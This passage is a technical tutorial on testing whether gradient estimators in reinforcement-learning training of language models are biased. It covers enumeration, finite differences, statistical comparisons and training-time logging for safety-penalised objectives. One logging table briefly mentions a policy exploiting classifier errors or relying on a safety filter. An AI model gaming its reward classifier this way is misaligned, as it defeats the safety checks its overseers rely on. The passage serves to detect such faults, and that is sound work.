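### Enumerating a small problem

The true gradient is a sum over all possible outputs, and a computer can evaluate that sum if there are no more than a million or so. Kunes and colleagues use toy problems with 20 yes/no choices, which have 2^20 possible outputs, or about a million. A toy language model with ten tokens and replies of four tokens has 10,000 possible outputs. The test should run the actual training code and replace only the model and the check, because a clean rewrite would not contain the training code's bugs.

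We can sometimes compute the estimator's average without sampling noise too, by enumerating every possible batch and weighting each batch's update by its probability. The three-output policy with groups of two has nine possible batches. For GRPO with λ = 10, their weighted average is (0.21, 0.03, −0.24), as in the section on normalisation, whereas the exact gradient is (1.41, 1.11, −2.52).

Researchers often compare such vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Here it is 0.94. The cosine ignores length, which makes sense for optimisers such as AdamW that largely cancel the gradient's scale. But an estimator can have a high cosine and still be seriously wrong. With λ = 1, a gradient that omits the penalty, (0.21, −0.09, −0.12), still has a cosine of 0.87 with the correct one. It therefore helps to test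 the penalty alone, with the task reward set to zero. The correct gradient is then (0.12, 0.12, −0.24), and an estimator that misses the penalty returns zero. Methods that rescale rewards mix the two parts, so for them we have to compare the whole gradient component by component.

Wang and Bui ran an enumeration test on an autoencoder whose code had four choices with eight options each, giving 4,096 possible codes. At regular points in training, they compared the exact gradient with the mean of 1,024 estimates. ReinMax had the highest cosine, followed by ReinMax-CV and ReinMax-Rao, and all three beat the older estimators. ReinMax ranked first even though it was the noisiest of the three and the test slightly favours less noisy estimators, because the noise left in the mean lowers the cosine.

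Estimates can agree closely with each other and still have a large bias, so a small scatter is not evidence of a small bias. When Wang and Bui replaced the sampled choice in ReinMax's noisiest term with the most probable option, the standard deviation fell from 7.40 to 2.87, but the bias grew so much that the modified estimator didn't work for training. In Shah and colleagues' exact test on yes/no sequences, which used 200 trials of 1,000 sequences each, K1 in the loss also had a relatively low variance and a high bias.

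### Finite differences with shared random numbers

When there are too many outputs to enumerate, we can move a parameter slightly up and down, score both versions, and divide the difference in score by the distance between the two parameter values. Using the same random noise for both versions removes most of the random variation in the result.

In the running example, shifting θ by 0.1 each way from 0 gives an estimate of how fast the expected penalty rises with θ. For each noise value ε, the program checks both ε + 0.1 and ε − 0.1 against the limit of 1. The two results differ only if ε lies between 0.9 and 1.1, which happens in 4.84% of draws. Each of those draws contributes 10/0.2 = 50 and the rest contribute 0, so the average is 50 × 0.0484 = 2.42. Before rounding, this average differs from the exact rate, 10φ(1), by less than 0.00001.

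Variance is a bigger problem. The standard deviation per sample is 50 · √(0.0484 × 0.9516), or about 10.7, so a standard error of 0.1 requires about 11,500 samples, each scored twice. If the two versions used separate noise instead of sharing it, the standard deviation would be 25.9 and the test would need about 67,000 samples. Sharing noise helps even more where the reward is smooth. The speed part of the reward changes by exactly 0.2 in every pair, so it adds no variance.

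| Shift each way | Average at θ = 0 (exact 2.42) | Standard deviation | Samples for a standard error of 0.1 | Average at θ = 1 (exact 3.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.42 | 34.7 | 120,000 | 3.99 |
| 0.1 | 2.42 | 10.7 | 11,500 | 3.98 |
| 0.5 | 2.42 | 4.3 | 1,800 | 3.83 |
| 1 | 2.39 | 2.5 | 620 | 3.41 |

The shift acts like a smoothing width, so its bias is again unusually small at θ = 0. A shift that seems harmless there may cause significant bias at other values of θ.

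Detecting a large bias takes far fewer samples than detecting a small one. The pathwise gradient of the penalty is zero, so it is off by the full 2.42, and about 180 samples are enough to make that gap three standard errors. Detecting a 5% bias at the same threshold would take about 70,000.

For yes/no choices, Kunes and colleagues describe a similar method that flips a choice instead of shifting a parameter. The program samples all the choices, then flips one while keeping the others fixed. It subtracts the score with that choice at 0 from the score with it at 1. If the choices are independent, the average difference is the exact derivative with respect to that choice's probability. Doing this for all K choices takes K extra evaluations per sample. Another version needs only one extra evaluation because it flips one choice at random and multiplies the result by K, but the estimate gets noisier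 as K grows.

Shared random numbers stop helping once the two versions take different paths. If a filter resamples in one version but not in the other, every later random number goes to a different step. Giving each step its own seed fixes this, but it helps little with language models, because their replies diverge after the first changed token.

### Comparing averages on the real model

For a real model, the reference is a score-function gradient estimated from many fresh samples, with a leave-one-out baseline and without clipping or division by the standard deviation or length. The reference estimator and the one being tested should use the same frozen parameters and the same stated objective. The program should record both gradients before the optimiser changes them.

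Storing a full gradient for every batch takes too much memory for a large model. Recording the gradient for a few parameters, or its component along a few fixed random directions, is enough. Random directions can miss a bias that affects only a small part of the model. It is also useful to record the component along the gradient of a known unsafe reply's log-probability, because this shows whether the update makes that reply less likely.

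We can decide whether a gap between two averages is bias or noise by dividing it by its standard error. Suppose we compare the running example's wide smoothing, h = 2, with the score-function gradient at θ = 0, using 1,000 samples for each and the mean reward as baseline. The averages should be near −0.61 and −1.42, with standard errors of 0.01 and 0.13. The gap of 0.81 is about six standard errors, which noise would almost never produce. With four times as many samples, this gap would stay near 0.81 and grow to about 13 standard errors, whereas a gap caused by noise would typically halve.

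With 20 directions and a threshold of two standard errors, even an unbiased estimator should produce about one false alarm. A threshold of three standard errors cuts the chance of any false alarm to about 5%. A small gap doesn't prove that the bias is zero. With a standard error of 0.13, a gap of zero is compatible with a bias of about 0.25 in either direction.

The sample must also contain violations, or the two averages can agree even if one estimator ignores the penalty. If violations are rare, an early checkpoint or a set of adversarial prompts with a violation rate of 10% or more makes a better test.

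The total bias over all parameters is harder to measure because noise inflates it. A batch gradient ĝ with true average g satisfies

E‖ĝ‖² = ‖g‖² + V/B,

where V is the variance per sample, summed over all parameters, and B is the batch size. *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (2025) removes the extra term by splitting the batch in two and multiplying the halves' gradients together, component by component, before adding up. The noise in the halves is independent, so the sum averages exactly ‖g‖². We can use the same trick for bias. Compute the difference between the two estimators' averages on each half of the samples, then multiply the two differences. The result averages the squared length of the bias. A single result can be negative, so the test needs several repetitions.

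### Measured agreement with the true gradient

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough measurement of this kind in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*. They trained policies on two simulated control tasks, Pendulum and HalfCheetah (a running robot), with a single graded score at the end of each episode. At fixed checkpoints, they estimated the true gradient from about two million episodes. As a check, they split the episodes in half, and the gradient estimates from the two halves had a cosine similarity of at least 0.986.

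They compared GRPO, without division by the standard deviation, with PPO. Their version of PPO partly replaces the observed outcome with a critic's predictions, a practice known as bootstrapping. It usually lowers variance, but errors in the critic cause bias. Two numbers described each estimator. The alignment c is the cosine between its average and the true gradient, and the noise scale ν is its variance per sample divided by the squared length of its average. The expected cosine for a batch of size B is then roughly

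c / √(1 + ν/B).

Wei and colleagues estimated c and ν from batches of 65,536 episodes and used the formula to predict the cosine for smaller batches. The median error was 0.003 on HalfCheetah and 0.015 on Pendulum. As episodes lengthened from 5 to 200 steps, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 on HalfCheetah and from 13 to 533 on Pendulum. On HalfCheetah, PPO had lower alignment than GRPO at every checkpoint from update 500 on, and a lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons. Heavier use of the critic's predictions reduced alignment more as training went on.

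The formula shows that a single batch can make a biased estimator look better than an unbiased one. Suppose the unbiased estimator has a noise scale of 4,032, and the biased one has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 100. With 1,024 samples, the expected cosine is 0.45 for the unbiased estimator and 0.76 for the biased one. With 65,536 samples, they are 0.97 and 0.80. Cosines also become unreliable near convergence, where the true gradient is small and mostly noise remains. The absolute difference between the averages is a better measure there.

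There is less evidence for language models. Wei and colleagues used compressed gradients to check how group size affects the cosine, but they measured alignment and noise scale only on the control tasks. *GradAlign* (2026) reports how repeatable such cosines are for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. It compared gradients from training problems with gradients from validation problems, and estimated each cosine twice with different random seeds. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.30 with 32 samples per problem, 0.49 with 128 and 0.79 with 512. A cosine estimated from a few dozen samples per problem is therefore a poor basis for choosing between estimators.

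### Training with both estimators

A bias found at one checkpoint may not matter by the end of training, and a small bias may accumulate. The last test is to train a policy with each of the two estimators until both policies stop improving, using several random seeds and tuning the learning rate separately for each estimator. The test then measures task reward and violations with the hard check on held-out prompts. Distinguishing a 1% violation rate from a 1.5% rate at three standard errors takes about 9,000 outputs per policy.

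A biased estimator can lower the violation rate and still do worse on the objective. In the running example, the substitute slope of 1 within distance 1 of the limit cut violations from 4.8% to 1.1%, but it lowered the expected reward, including penalties, from −1.14 to −1.39. Continuing to train that policy with the unbiased estimator can confirm that bias caused the difference. The true gradient there is +0.70, so θ would rise from −1.28 and the objective would improve.

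Variance can also make a training run fail. In one of Kunes and colleagues' toy problems, the cost is the squared distance between the number of ones among 20 choices and 0.499. Two unbiased estimators, one of them REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline, often failed to converge. Repeating the comparison with larger batches helps to separate the effects of bias and variance, because larger batches reduce only the variance.

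Wei and colleagues' experiments with a 3-billion-parameter language model fit this pattern. With batches of 16 answers to mathematics problems, PPO with heavy bootstrapping reached a test accuracy of 44.7% and GRPO 43.3%. With batches of 4,096, PPO reached 46.9% and GRPO 48.1%. This version of GRPO divided by the standard deviation, so it wasn't an unbiased reference.

The learning rate has to change with the batch size for such a comparison to be fair. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that doubling the prompts per batch from 128 to 256 slowed learning per reply when the learning rate stayed the same. Multiplying the learning rate by √2, the square root of the increase in batch size, kept the two runs close together.

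### What to log during training

These tests cover a few checkpoints. Between them, a handful of logged quantities can reveal a fault early.

| Quantity | Warning sign | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate before and after the filter | Near zero after it, steady or rising before it | The objective doesn't penalise unsafe proposals |
| Share of samples discarded | Rises along with the survivors' reward | The baseline uses only the survivors |
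| Share of groups with identical rewards | Close to 100% | Too few useful comparisons, so noise or the KL term dominates |
| Rate of filter intervention | Stays high after the return levels off | The projection removes the inward gradient, or the policy relies on the filter |
| Gradient norm | Zero for the penalty alone | The hard check blocks backpropagation |
| Gradient norm | Rare, large spikes | The smoothing width or temperature is too low, or importance weights are erratic |
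| Drift from the reference model | Doesn't respond to the KL weight | The KL term has the wrong gradient |
| Gap between substitute score and hard verdict | Widens | The smoothing is too wide, or the policy exploits classifier errors |

The share of groups with identical rewards is easier to interpret alongside the violation rate. If every prompt has a violation rate of 1% and rewards depend only on whether a response passes, about 92% of groups of eight will have identical rewards. A share of 100% at the same overall rate would suggest that a few prompts always fail while the rest always pass. Logging all-pass and all-fail groups separately shows which prompts need attention.

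A large gradient norm can be mostly noise. With a noise scale of 4,032 and a batch of 1,024, the measured norm is typically about 2.2 times the true one. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* points out that when noise dominates, the norm should fall as the batch grows. The dot product of the gradients from two half-batches gives a less biased estimate of the squared norm from the same data.

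The best baseline for judging drift is a run without a KL penalty. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the stable runs with K1 in the loss performed much like runs with the KL weight set to zero, which is consistent with K1's gradient averaging to zero.

For the gap between score and verdict, *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) gives a formula for the cosine between the gradients that two rewards produce on the same replies. Let A and Â be the lists of advantages under the true and the substitute reward, and let K be the matrix of inner products between the replies' log-probability gradients. Then

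cos = AᵀKÂ / √(AᵀKA · ÂᵀKÂ).

If the replies' gradients are perpendicular and equally long, K cancels and the cosine depends only on the advantages. Suppose four replies have verdicts of 1, 1, 1 and 0 and classifier scores of 0.90, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.45. The classifier ranks the failure last, but the cosine is only 0.60, because most of the update goes towards the first reply instead of away from the failure.

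### From symptoms to a cause

Suppose a developer trains the running example with a penalty of 5 and a smoothing width of 2, starting at θ = 0 with steps of 0.1 times the gradient. Over about 75 steps, the smoothed objective improves from −1.64 to −1.50, and the gradient is steady from batch to batch. But the hard violation rate rises from 16% to 50%, and the objective computed with the hard check falls from −0.79 to −1.50.

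Noise is an unlikely cause, since the estimates agree closely and θ moves steadily in one direction. The penalty might be too small to outweigh the reward for speed, or the smoothed gradient might be wrong. A finite-difference test with the hard check at θ = 0 can distinguish the two. It gives a gradient of about −0.21, so the penalty is large enough to lower θ from there. The smoothed gradient has the opposite sign, at +0.19. With about 1,600 shared-noise samples, the gap between the two gradients is three standard errors.

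The error therefore comes from the smoothing width. Reducing it to 0.5 changes the estimated gradient to −0.20, close to the correct value. It also raises the standard deviation per sample from about 0.2 to 1.4, so the developer needs larger batches.
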